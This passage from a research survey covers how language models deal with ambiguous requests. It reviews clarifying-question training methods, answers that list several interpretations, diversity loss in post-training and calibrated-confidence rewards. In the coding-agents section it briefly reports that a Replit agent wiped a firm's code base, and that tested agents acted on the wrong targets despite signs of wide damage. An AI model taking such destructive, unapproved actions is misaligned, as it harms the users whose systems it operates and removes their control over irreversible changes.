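But Su and Cardie argue for this explanation without testing it. They measured no rewards and didn't compare models before and after training on human ratings. Training on ordinary text could also produce the habit of answering without asking, because web pages that pose a trivia question usually go on to answer it. Researchers could test this by counting the clarifying questions one model asks at each stage of its training. If it almost never asked any before training on human ratings, raters' preferences at most preserved the habit. The weak recognition of ambiguity in the earlier table could also explain the habit, since a model that can barely tell ambiguous questions from clear ones would annoy people if it asked for clarification whenever it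 guessed that a question was ambiguous.

### What developers ask for

Developers don't want their models to ask about every ambiguous request. OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants in a public document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and usually to attempt the task while mentioning what further information would help. It illustrated this with examples:

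| Request | Preferred response | Response marked as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | List those in Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another Rochester | Ask which Rochester |
| The roster of the Giants | Ask which team, or use a remembered fact about the user | Give the San Francisco roster without any context |
| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Ask about tone and memories | Write a generic card |
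| Translate Python code to JavaScript, output only code | Translate it, with a comment naming the assumed environment | Ask where the code will run |

The snake question shows why stating an assumption can be better than asking a clarifying question. Asking "Which film?" adds an exchange for every user. Replying "Sterling Holloway, in the 1967 film" adds one only for the 4/9 of users who meant the other film, and naming both actors with their films adds none. The case for asking is stronger when an error is serious or hard to undo. OpenAI gives the examples of a financial transaction and a text meant for a spouse that goes to an ex.

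This policy treats errors differently from right-or-wrong scoring. OpenAI ranked a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer last, so a model that is likely to be wrong should hedge or not answer. But hedging a right answer still counts slightly against the model, and which answer is right again depends on which film the user meant.

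OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a revised version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model that gets an ambiguous question should cover the possible meanings if possible and seek clarification as needed. For the snake question, that favours giving both names. The Model Spec describes a goal, though, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

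Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, states a similar preference but relies more on character and judgement than on rules. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. It warns that waiting for a person during long autonomous tasks can waste a lot of time, and suggests that Claude find a way to ask someone while it keeps working, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It considers a pause most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

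By these standards, a model fails when it guesses silently, at least when the readings are about equally likely, as with the Giants. A clarification rate of 1% isn't a failure in itself. Su and Cardie's categories don't separate silent guesses from answers that state an assumption, so their results can't show how far the models were from what developers wanted.

### Vague requests in real conversations

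Trivia questions also make a wrong guess seem less harmful than it often is. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 249,834 conversations with Claude on its website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. An automated system classified the conversations, and the Stanford researchers saw only grouped results. More than half of the conversations with an assessable task involved work that affected other people, was hard to undo or carried high stakes in some other way. Most users still described what they wanted loosely.

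The classifier found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. The first column of numbers below gives Shao and colleagues' figure for each source of friction, and the second converts it to a share of all conversations.

| Source of friction | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Vague request | 18.8% | 9.3% |
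| Vague request that the model then misread | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| The model alone, for example invented facts or missing abilities | 38.6% | 19.2% |
| User with hostile aims | 0.6% | 0.3% |

About three in ten conversations had trouble involving a vague request, and in about two-thirds of those the model also misread the request. These conversations are much more recent than the models in Su and Cardie's study, and the users wanted something done.

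The figures don't measure how much trouble a clarifying question would have prevented. Friction here includes "clarification loops", so a conversation in which Claude asked a useful question could also count as friction. Many vague requests also don't have distinct interpretations to choose between. Someone who wants help with a brand identity, for example, may not have decided what they want, and a question with two options wouldn't settle it.

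Shao and colleagues checked the classification only lightly. For each category, they labelled ten conversations from another collection by hand. The classifier at first matched 56% of their labels, and they adjusted its instructions until it matched all of them. Because they used the same conversations to adjust it, the final match is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones.

Users made most of the repairs. In 49.7% of the conversations with friction, they corrected the misunderstanding directly or supplied what was missing, and in another 22.3% they reworded or retried the request. Direct repairs led to a productive outcome 61.8% of the time, compared with 67.1% when users asked questions to locate the misunderstanding or otherwise spelled out what they meant. Rewording worked less well. Users probably chose different responses for different problems, so the comparison can't prove that one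 works better, but it suggests that identifying the misunderstanding helps more than trying again.

Users can correct a misreading only if they notice it. Someone who has just watched the 1967 film might ask who voiced the snake and get the answer "Scarlett Johansson". They may believe it and close the chat, and that conversation would probably count as free of friction.

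## Training models to ask clarifying questions

A clarifying question would have caught the wrong film before the user closed the chat, but it would also have delayed everyone who meant the 2016 version. A simple calculation shows when that trade is worth making. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −1, and a question costs the user 0.1. If a model gives its favoured reading a probability of p and can answer correctly under every reading, then

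value of answering = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

value of asking = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

At 60% confidence, answering is worth 0.2 and asking 0.9. Answering is better only above 95% confidence, where 2p − 1 exceeds 0.9.

The model can also answer under two readings at once. The table assumes that the longer reply costs the user 0.05 to read.

| Situation | Answer | Ask | List two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings, 60% and 40% | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
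| Three readings, 60%, 30% and 10% | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Two readings, 98% and 2% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Two readings, 60% and 40%, but the model gets only 70% of clarified questions right | −0.16 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Clear question, model 60% sure of the fact | 0.20 | 0.10 | – |

A list is better than a question when it covers every reading and is quick to read. In the last row, the user has nothing to clarify, so asking a question incurs a 0.1 penalty and has no benefit.

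Decision theorists call the expected improvement from a reply its value of information. In the first row it is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, well above the penalty for asking. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models estimate this quantity before each question by assigning probabilities to the user's possible intents and simulating replies. They compared this with the usual method of asking until confidence passes a fixed threshold. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. A fixed threshold stays the same even when the stakes change. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 10 instead of 1, the model in the first row should ask unless it is more than 99.1% sure.

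### Early methods

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, who introduced semantic entropy, also developed *CLAM* (2022), a clarification method that involves no training. CLAM prompts the model with a few labelled examples to judge whether a question is ambiguous, and uses the probability of the word "True" as the ambiguity score. If the score is high, a second prompt makes the model write a clarifying question, and the model then answers using the user's reply.

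The test of CLAM used 200 trivia questions and 200 ambiguous versions of them, made by changes such as replacing "Dame Judi Dench" with "she". An OpenAI model from 2022 got 34% right by default and 37.5% when instructed to ask about ambiguous questions. CLAM raised this to 54.8%. Always asking did almost as well, at 53.5%, but its score fell to 48.3% when a correct answer after a needless question counted as only 0.8, while CLAM's fell only to 54.4%. These questions are unusually easy to flag, though, because a reader can see that "she" lacks a name without knowing anything about English actors, whereas the question about the snake looks complete.

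In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2023) tried to identify the questions where a user's clarification would improve the model's answer. Their method, Intent-Sim, simulates several exchanges between the model and a user, then computes the entropy of the intents that the simulated users express. For the snake question, six simulated users might name the 1967 film and four the 2016 one, which gives an entropy of 0.67 nats. For the birthday question, the simulated users would all express the same intent, so the entropy should be near zero even though the model's answers vary. When a system could ask about only 10% of the inputs, choosing them with Intent-Sim improved performance twice as much as choosing them at random. Intent-Sim outperformed the other methods tested in four of six combinations of model and task.

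Zhang and Choi also found that giving GPT-3 a suitable clarifying question and reply raised its accuracy on AmbigQA from 22.7% to 40.8% when every reading counted equally, and from 51.8% to 61.8% when common readings counted for more. The second gain is smaller because a direct answer already suits most users, but it better indicates how much asking would help in practice.

### Crediting a question for the answer it leads to

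A rater who sees only "Which film do you mean?" can't tell whether it will lead to a good answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, therefore let the conversation continue before scoring the question:

1. The model produces six candidate clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. For each correct answer in the dataset, a simulated user who wants that answer replies to each question.
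3. A second model answers, using the user's reply.
4. Each candidate's score is the share of simulated users who end up with the answer they wanted.
5. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

With one simulated user for each *Jungle Book* film, the scores might be:

| Candidate | 1967 user gets | 2016 user gets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sterling Holloway" | Holloway | Holloway | 1/2 |
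| "Which film do you mean?" | Holloway | Johansson | 1 |
| "Do you mean Kaa, the python?" | Holloway | Holloway | 1/2 |

The question about Kaa sounds helpful, but both users say yes to it, so it ties with the direct answer and loses.

The rankings then supply pairs of better and worse replies for direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that minimizes

loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(better)/π₀(better)] − β ln[π(worse)/π₀(worse)])

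Here π is the probability of a reply under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under the model before this stage, and σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better reply becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

Before this stage, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on clarifying questions written by GPT-4. Of the 8,800 questions, half distinguished between answers listed by human annotators and half between answers sampled from Llama 2. A tenth were kept for development. The table shows F1 scores comparing the answers simulated users received with the correct answers on 1,960 AmbigQA questions.

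| System | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, fine-tuned on examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then DPO with scores for the question alone | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then DPO with scores from later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, DPO with scores from later turns | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

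The third and fourth rows use the same candidate questions and differ only in the scoring, so comparing them is the fairest test of whether scoring should take later turns into account. Waiting for those turns added 4.4 to 5.6 points, which supports the view that judging single replies makes it hard for models to learn to ask good questions. The result doesn't prove that human raters taught chatbots not to ask questions, because the raters here were all software.

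It is less clear where the gain came from. Many of the test questions had only one correct answer, so clarification should have helped little with them. But with Llama 2, the best system gained 12.9 points over direct answers on these questions and 11.4 on the ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the question is clear. A less favorable explanation is that the simulated user, which knew the target answer, gave hints. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply such as "the one from the 1990s" could still narrow it down. A real user asking for somebody's birthday couldn't give such a hint.

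Learning when to ask was also harder than learning what to ask. The Llama 2 system that could choose asked for clarification on about 56% of the questions. Its choices matched the human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. Zhang and colleagues argue that the labels are the wrong target, since a clarifying question is useless if the model can't answer the clarified version. They also measured whether the model answered directly when the question was clear and its answer correct. On this measure, it scored 61.9%, compared with 55.4% for random choices. This is an improvement, but a user would still get many needless clarifying questions.

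### Learning from a few conversations

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. It starts from conversations in which people have labelled the right action at each turn. If the right action is to ask a question, a language model writes a direct answer as the worse reply, and vice versa, so the replies in each pair differ in action and not just wording. During training, the model being trained also writes replies. If it chooses the wrong action, its reply becomes the worse one in the pair. If it chooses the right action, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the reply counts as better only if the final answer is good enough.

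In one test about company accounts, a user asked for a firm's total liabilities, and the table covered two years. A model fine-tuned on 50 conversations replied "$909", the 2019 figure. The ACT model, trained on the same 50 conversations, asked which year and then gave the 2018 figure of $1,305. On this dataset, ACT's answers after a clarifying question had an F1 of 57.2, compared with 43.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. ACT scored 50.1 without the simulated conversations, so crediting questions for the results of later turns helped here too.

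The results were weaker on questions about short passages, where few questions needed clarification. Trained on 250 conversations, an ordinary form of DPO chose the right action 88.0% of the time, with an average F1 of 46.8 over the two actions. A model that never asked would get the same scores. ACT scored 86.2% and 53.3, so it had learned only a little about when to ask.

In a third test, on database requests, ACT chose correctly between asking and answering 99.2% of the time after 100 conversations, but only 48.0% of its final database queries gave the right result. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) also separates choosing when to ask from answering correctly, and identifies answering after the clarification as the bottleneck.

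### Setting a price for questions and words

Both methods assume that clarification costs every user the same. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, instead put the costs in the prompt and trained a model to maximize

reward = accuracy − α × (questions asked) − β × (words in the final answer)

Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100, with a penalty of α for each question and β for each word. Suppose 5/9 of users mean the 1967 film. Answering "Sterling Holloway" then has an expected reward of 56 − 2β, asking first has 100 − α − 2β, and a seven-word list of both actors with their years has 100 − 7β. If α is 20 and β is 0.1, the list has the highest expected reward, at 99.3. If α is 2 and β is 5, as might suit a voice assistant, asking first has the highest, at 88.

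One copy of Gemma 2 9B played the user and another played the assistant. For each question and pair of penalties, Berant and colleagues found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all readings of the question, then fine-tuned the assistant on the best conversations that followed that sequence. Averaging keeps a lucky guess about what one simulated user meant from being mistaken for good judgement.

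After training, the assistant asked clarifying questions in 54.8% of conversations when questions carried no penalty and 18.3% when the penalty was 20. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the penalties in its prompt but did not receive this training, asked more often as the penalty rose, from 23.6% to 49.6%. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, from 33.9% to 22.4%. The trained assistant asked for clarification on 26% of unambiguous questions, compared with 40% of ambiguous ones. On ambiguous questions, its average reward was 6.6, compared with 1.3 for the original model answering directly and 3.6 for a version fine-tuned only on direct answers. Part of its advantage came from better-formatted answers.

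### Using disagreement as the label

ACT needs human labels, and the other two methods need lists of correct answers. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) instead uses disagreement between models. Five language models answer a query, and the system calculates the semantic entropy of their answers. An entropy of at least 0.45 counts in favor of clarification, so one answer that differs in meaning from the other four is enough, since that split gives 0.50 nats. Another model judges whether the query lacks essential information, and a further model decides if this judgment conflicts with the entropy result. For queries that need clarification, the system writes three questions, simulates the user's replies and keeps the question that reduces the entropy most. An 8-billion-parameter model then learns from about 10,000 such examples, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

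Five models can disagree about an obscure birthday, as samples from one model can, even though the question is clear. The results on CLAMBER fit this concern. A model trained on labels from entropy alone was right 48.6% of the time about whether to ask, and one trained on the completeness judgement alone was right 51.4% of the time. Combining the two gave 62.0%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 65.2%. ClariLM, an earlier system, got 64.2% but used about 120,000 training examples. It did better than CLAIM on a set of vague task instructions (89.7% against 87.0%), so CLAIM's main advantage is that it needs less training data.

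Choosing questions by how much they reduce entropy had a clearer benefit. On ClariLM's own test set, it raised the share of questions about the right missing detail from 43.1% to 55.2%.

### A robot that asks when two options remain

A robot's user may care more about a limit on errors than about the average burden of answering questions. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) provides such a limit with conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of options instead of one. Its system, KnowNo, works with a language model that plans a robot's actions. When the robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, the model lists four possible actions, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each of the five a probability.

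Ren and colleagues keep only the options whose probability reaches a threshold. To set it, they collect 400 similar situations with known correct actions and rank the probabilities that the model gave to those actions from highest to lowest. For a target success rate of 85%, they use the 341st as the threshold, because 85% of 401 (the 400 situations plus a new one) is 340.85, which rounds up to 341. In a new situation of the same kind, the correct action's probability is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking, so the chance that it reaches the threshold is at least 341/401, just over 85%. They make the threshold slightly stricter to allow for an unlucky choice of the 400 situations.

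If the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks which to use. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.9, only that option remains and the robot acts.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but the robot then has to ask more often. In a kitchen test, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. A robot that never asked for help chose a correct plan 62% of the time. A simpler method that added up the model's probabilities needed help in 81% of cases to do as well as KnowNo. With GPT-3.5, whose probabilities favoured the last two letters on the list, KnowNo asked for help in 86% of cases.

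The 85% is an average over situations like the 400, so it isn't guaranteed for one particular bowl or for a different kitchen. It also holds only if the person always chooses the correct option. KnowNo doesn't separate ambiguity from missing knowledge, but this matters less for a robot than for a chatbot, because a person standing in the kitchen can usually tell the robot what to do in either case.

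### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

Software agents can work for hours before anyone looks at the result. If an agent has a 10% chance of misreading a three-hour task, starting without a question wastes 18 minutes on average, so a question that takes two minutes is worthwhile. The question may not be worthwhile if the user is asleep and the agent does nothing until morning. Some errors are hard to reverse. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 news report that an agent from the company Replit wiped a firm's code base.

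*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested how five set-ups of the agents OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex handle vague instructions for running software systems. It used 69 families of tasks based on real incidents and varied how clear the goal was, how clearly the instruction identified its target, and how much damage an action could do, while keeping the safe action the same. Unclear targets were the main reason that agents acted on the wrong thing, and signs that an action could do wide damage had only a weak effect. The calculation at the start of this section implies that agents should become much more cautious as the possible damage grows, so their weak response to these signs is a more serious failing than a low rate of questions.

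Other tests try to establish whether a question was needed. *AM-Bench* (2026) runs agents on complete and incomplete versions of the same task. If an agent succeeds with the full instructions and fails without a detail, the missing detail probably caused the failure. *ClarEval* (2026) takes 750 clear programming problems and makes each ambiguous in three ways, so the correct solution is still known.

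The prompt can affect a test's result as much as the missing detail does. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from long tasks, then warns the agent in the prompt that the task "may be missing critical information" and instructs it to use a tool for asking the user. This tests whether an agent can find missing information after such a warning, which an agent in actual use would usually not get.

### Needless questions

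A model trained to ask clarifying questions could interrupt users constantly instead of silently guessing what they mean. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) criticises earlier research for overlooking the long, frustrating conversations that clarification can cause. The false alarms in the systems above show that this risk is real.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues offer the best reply so far. Like Dong and colleagues' method, their method, REVOIR, estimates the value of a question during the conversation, but it also accounts for users who correct a wrong answer without being asked. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, and each question or correction subtracts 0.1. At 60% confidence, answering first is then worth 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.96, compared with 0.9 for asking. When simulated users could correct answers, REVOIR asked less and needed fewer clarifications and corrections in total than the other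 methods.

In a simulated kitchen, an agent had to cook to a user's unstated preferences. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of them, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, which asked about five times as many. More reasoning alone didn't have this effect. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher reasoning settings, apparently because it spent the extra effort on the answer.

Relying on corrections works only if the user can see the mistake, which is easier when the reply states the interpretation it assumes. The simulated users knew which interpretation they wanted and rejected answers that didn't fit it, so corrections look more dependable than they would be for trivia questions.

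### Users who haven't decided

All these calculations assume that the user already has an intent. A user who hasn't settled on a brand identity may pick at random if the model asks whether the tone should be playful or serious, and the model would then treat an arbitrary choice as a firm instruction. Showing two short drafts would probably help more, because people can often recognise what they like before they can describe it. REVOIR allows for corrections, which fits this approach, but it still models the user's intent as fixed before the conversation starts.

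Users can also be sure of something false, so *When and What to Ask* (2026) trains models on two kinds of conversation. In one, the query lacks details and the model gets credit for asking about them. In the other, the user makes a misleading claim that the model has to correct.

### Simulated users who answer too well

Most of this research uses language models to simulate users, since thousands of conversations with people would be slow and expensive. These simulated users read every question, reply at once and have a precisely defined goal. In CLAM, the simulated user was given the unambiguous version of the question. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* notes that other simulators get hints about the final solution, and gives its own only the preferences needed to resolve the ambiguity.

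Researchers have checked some of the simulations against people. Human annotators agreed with Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' simulated user on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. This supports the simulated user's judgements of answers, but doesn't show that it tolerates questions as real users would. Yang and colleagues had experts and ordinary users compare replies, and CLAIM won more often than it lost against most other models, with more ties against the strongest. These judges did not take part in the conversations themselves.

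*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) goes further by having human participants answer the questions. A trained assistant produced results closer to the intended reference than the model it was built from. It also asked fewer yes-or-no questions and used about 2,700 tokens per round instead of 5,600, mostly because it wrote less hidden reasoning. This is better evidence that training can help real users, although the participants had agreed to answer questions and may be more patient than someone who just wants a quick answer.

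## Giving several interpretations or answers in one response

If a model answers every likely reading of a request at once, a user who wants a quick answer can skip the clarifying question. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reply with up to five interpretations of a request, each paired with an answer.

One example is a request to a film database, "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The model has to turn this into a query in SQL, a standard database language. The budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers, and each reading needs its own query.

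| Interpretation | Condition in the query |
|---|---|
| The budget applies to both genres | (genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20 |
| The budget applies only to thrillers | genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller' AND budget = 20 |

The conditions differ only in a pair of brackets. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so without the brackets the budget condition applies only to the thrillers. Suppose the database contains a $20 million horror film, a $5 million horror film, a $20 million thriller and a $60 million thriller. Both queries return the two $20 million films, but the one without brackets also returns the $5 million horror film. Someone who can't read SQL would find it much easier to choose between the interpretations than between the queries.

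### Rewarding lists that are complete but not padded

The training data contain the correct answers to each question but no interpretations or clarifying questions. The model writes 16 replies to each question, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score depends on whether the question is ambiguous:

ambiguous question: recall = correct answers found / all correct answers

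clear question: precision = correct answers found / answers given

For the film request, listing both queries scores 1 and listing only one scores 1/2. Adding a wrong query does not lower the score. For a clear question, the right answer alone scores 1, but adding an unnecessary alternative lowers the score to 1/2.

If recall were the only reward, the model could safely give five answers to everything. If precision were the only reward, one correct query would already earn full marks on the film request, and the model would have no reason to add the other. With both rewards, the best reply depends on how likely the question is to be ambiguous. If that probability is a, and an ambiguous question has two answers, then

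value of listing two = a + (1 − a)/2

value of giving one = a/2 + (1 − a)

Listing two answers is better whenever a is above 1/2, so the mix of training questions matters. In Abg-CoQA, a collection of questions about short passages, only 11% of the training questions are ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata repeated these until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one. With this step, the model found every correct answer for 61.0% of the ambiguous test questions, compared with 15.5% without it. They attribute the difference to a training algorithm that learns too little from rare, hard examples. The calculation also suggests a simpler reason, which is that a model that can't tell which questions are ambiguous scores higher by giving one answer when most of them are clear.

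### How often the model found every answer

The table shows full coverage, the share of ambiguous questions for which the reply contained every correct answer. Ambrosia and AmbiQT both consist of database requests. The trained models' training data included examples from Ambrosia but none from AmbiQT.

| Method | Abg-CoQA | Ambrosia | AmbiQT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompted to list interpretations | 45.5% | 3.8% | 9.3% |
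| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned on correct lists | 20.3% | 58.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 61.0% | 74.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3 235B, prompted to list interpretations | 45.5% | 18.3% | 38.2% |

Fine-tuning worked on Ambrosia, but its benefit didn't carry over to AmbiQT, whereas much of the benefit of reinforcement learning did. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 reached at most 16.0% on Ambrosia. It found the right query for 78% to 84% of the clear requests, so its main difficulty was listing all the alternatives rather than writing SQL. The small model had the advantage of being trained on the kinds of ambiguity that Ambrosia tests. Its lead over the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model was 56 points on Ambrosia but 11 on AmbiQT.

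The trained model also listed too many interpretations. On the clear questions in Abg-CoQA, its reply contained the right answer 90.9% of the time, but only 40.7% of the answers it gave were right. Saparina and Lapata argue that extra interpretations are safer than silently guessing wrong. This is reasonable when an error would be serious, but if a model often lists alternatives for clear questions, users have little reason to take a list as a sign of ambiguity.

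The reward does not check the interpretations, so Saparina and Lapata had three annotators judge whether each interpretation fitted its answer, though not whether the answer was right. They judged 172 pairs from 60 ambiguous questions and found that the interpretation fitted in 90.0% of cases for Abg-CoQA and 91.7% for Ambrosia. In some failures, the model stated a sensible interpretation and then answered about a different person. In others, it wrote only that the question was ambiguous. A version trained to list answers without interpretations had almost the same coverage (61.8% on Abg-CoQA and 71.8% on Ambrosia), so the interpretations mainly help the reader.

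Repeated sampling was a poor substitute for training. When Saparina and Lapata sampled ten ordinary replies from the 4-billion-parameter model without that training, the replies never included every correct query for an ambiguous Ambrosia request. They conclude that the model's output distribution doesn't inherently capture ambiguity. This conclusion is too strong, because their sampling settings removed improbable tokens, and the network can still encode some information about an interpretation that never appears in the samples.

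### Why post-training narrows the answers

A chatbot's replies to the same prompt are often alike because post-training reduces their variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of this reduction to people's preference for familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had marked as equally correct, raters tended to find a reply more helpful if it was more probable under a model without post-training.

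Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward as a reply's true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its original probability. In the standard formula for post-training, where β limits how far the model can move, this gives

new probability ∝ (original probability)^γ × exp(usefulness/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Even if two replies are equally useful, any γ above 1 widens the gap between their original probabilities, as a low temperature does. Suppose raters accept Holloway and Johansson equally as the voice of the snake, and the model starts with probabilities of 5/9 for Holloway and 4/9 for Johansson. If γ is 10, these become about 90% and 10%.

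The ratings are weaker evidence than the formula might suggest. Familiar wording is often clearer, so raters may have been rewarding clarity. Equal marks for correctness don't rule this out.

Preference ratings also can't explain all of the narrowing. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release a copy from each training stage. They sampled 16 replies to each prompt and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the original model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

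| Version | Imitating example replies | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity before any preference training, while imitating about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct version learned from more varied examples and lost more of its diversity during preference training. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the choice of examples matters as well as the training method. The two sets of examples differed in several ways, though, so the comparison can't show that the number of source models caused the difference. RL-Zero kept its diversity but was only 50% to 61% accurate on school mathematics, compared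 with 93% for Think.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To separate these from useful alternatives, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct replies. On a test of formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so the model had stopped producing many acceptable replies. For mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, and for one coding test, less than 10%. Less variety can also make errors harder to spot. On questions about common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than using a single greedy answer, because the samples shared the misconception.

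### Asking for answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues recover some of the variety without further training by using verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks for several responses and a probability for each. A model may tell the same joke about coffee whenever someone asks for one joke, but when someone asks for five jokes with probabilities, even its most typical reply is a varied list.

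Asking a model for several responses with their probabilities made responses on creative writing tasks 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states in this way, its stated probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text (a KL divergence of 0.12). When they asked for one state at a time, it mostly named a few states, such as California and Texas.

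Asking for several responses may matter more than asking for probabilities. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the diversity of jokes at 1.83 when the model wrote them one at a time, 2.93 when it listed five, and 3.01 when it also gave probabilities. For poems, the probabilities made more of a difference (1.90, 2.07 and 2.39). *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers to a question. With up to 20 answers, GPT-4o covered 67% of the possible ones when asked plainly and 62% when it also had to give probabilities. Asking for probabilities made no difference for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

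Matching the frequencies in training text helps with variety, but those frequencies don't show which film a particular user means or whether the named actor is right. Kirchhof and colleagues' tests of self-description also give reason to doubt that such numbers match the model's own samples.

### Rewarding an accurate confidence

Training can tie a stated probability to the chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, answer it and state its confidence q, a number from 0 to 1. The reward is

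reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is correctness minus the Brier score.

Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right. If the model reports a confidence of 0.4, its reward is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 when the answer is right and −0.16 when it is wrong, or 0.16 on average. If it reports 1, its reward is 1 or −1, or −0.2 on average. Ordinary training for correctness would give an average reward of 0.4 in both cases, so the model would lose no reward by always claiming certainty.

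When the model's confidence is accurate, an answer with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p². The model therefore gets the highest average reward by choosing its most probable answer. Deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 doesn't help, because the reward for that is exactly 0. It would help if the reward contained only the squared error, since an answer with an accurate confidence of 40% would then average −0.24. It would also help if log loss replaced the squared error, because the same answer would average about −0.27 even with credit for correctness.

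Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions from which they had removed some of the evidence. Its expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a version trained only for correctness, and its accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). A model that always claimed 100% confidence and was right 63% of the time would also have an error of 0.37. On six other question sets, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still high enough to mislead users.

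### Several answers, each with a confidence

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended this reward to a list of answers:

reward = number of correct answers − average of (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

In one example, a patient had a fever and was coughing up blood, and the model gave tuberculosis a confidence of 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. If tuberculosis and pneumonia count as correct, the squared errors are 0.36, 0.49 and 0.09. Their average is 0.31, so the reward is 2 − 0.31 = 1.69. A separate reward for distinct answers keeps the model from repeating its most probable answer.

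Puri and colleagues compared lists of three answers with three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer. They also trained versions of both models without the confidence term. In the table, each arrow goes from the result for the separate samples to the result for the list.

| Task and reward | Correct answers per set of three | Tokens per set | Accuracy of the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
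| Diagnosis, correctness only | 0.62 → 0.79 | 1,191 → 677 | 0.50 → 0.42 |
| Diagnosis, with confidences | 0.65 → 0.77 | 1,378 → 510 | 0.55 → 0.43 |
| Coding, correctness only | 0.98 → 1.35 | 512 → 235 | 0.29 → 0.49 |
| Coding, with confidences | 0.89 → 1.38 | 518 → 251 | 0.27 → 0.48 |
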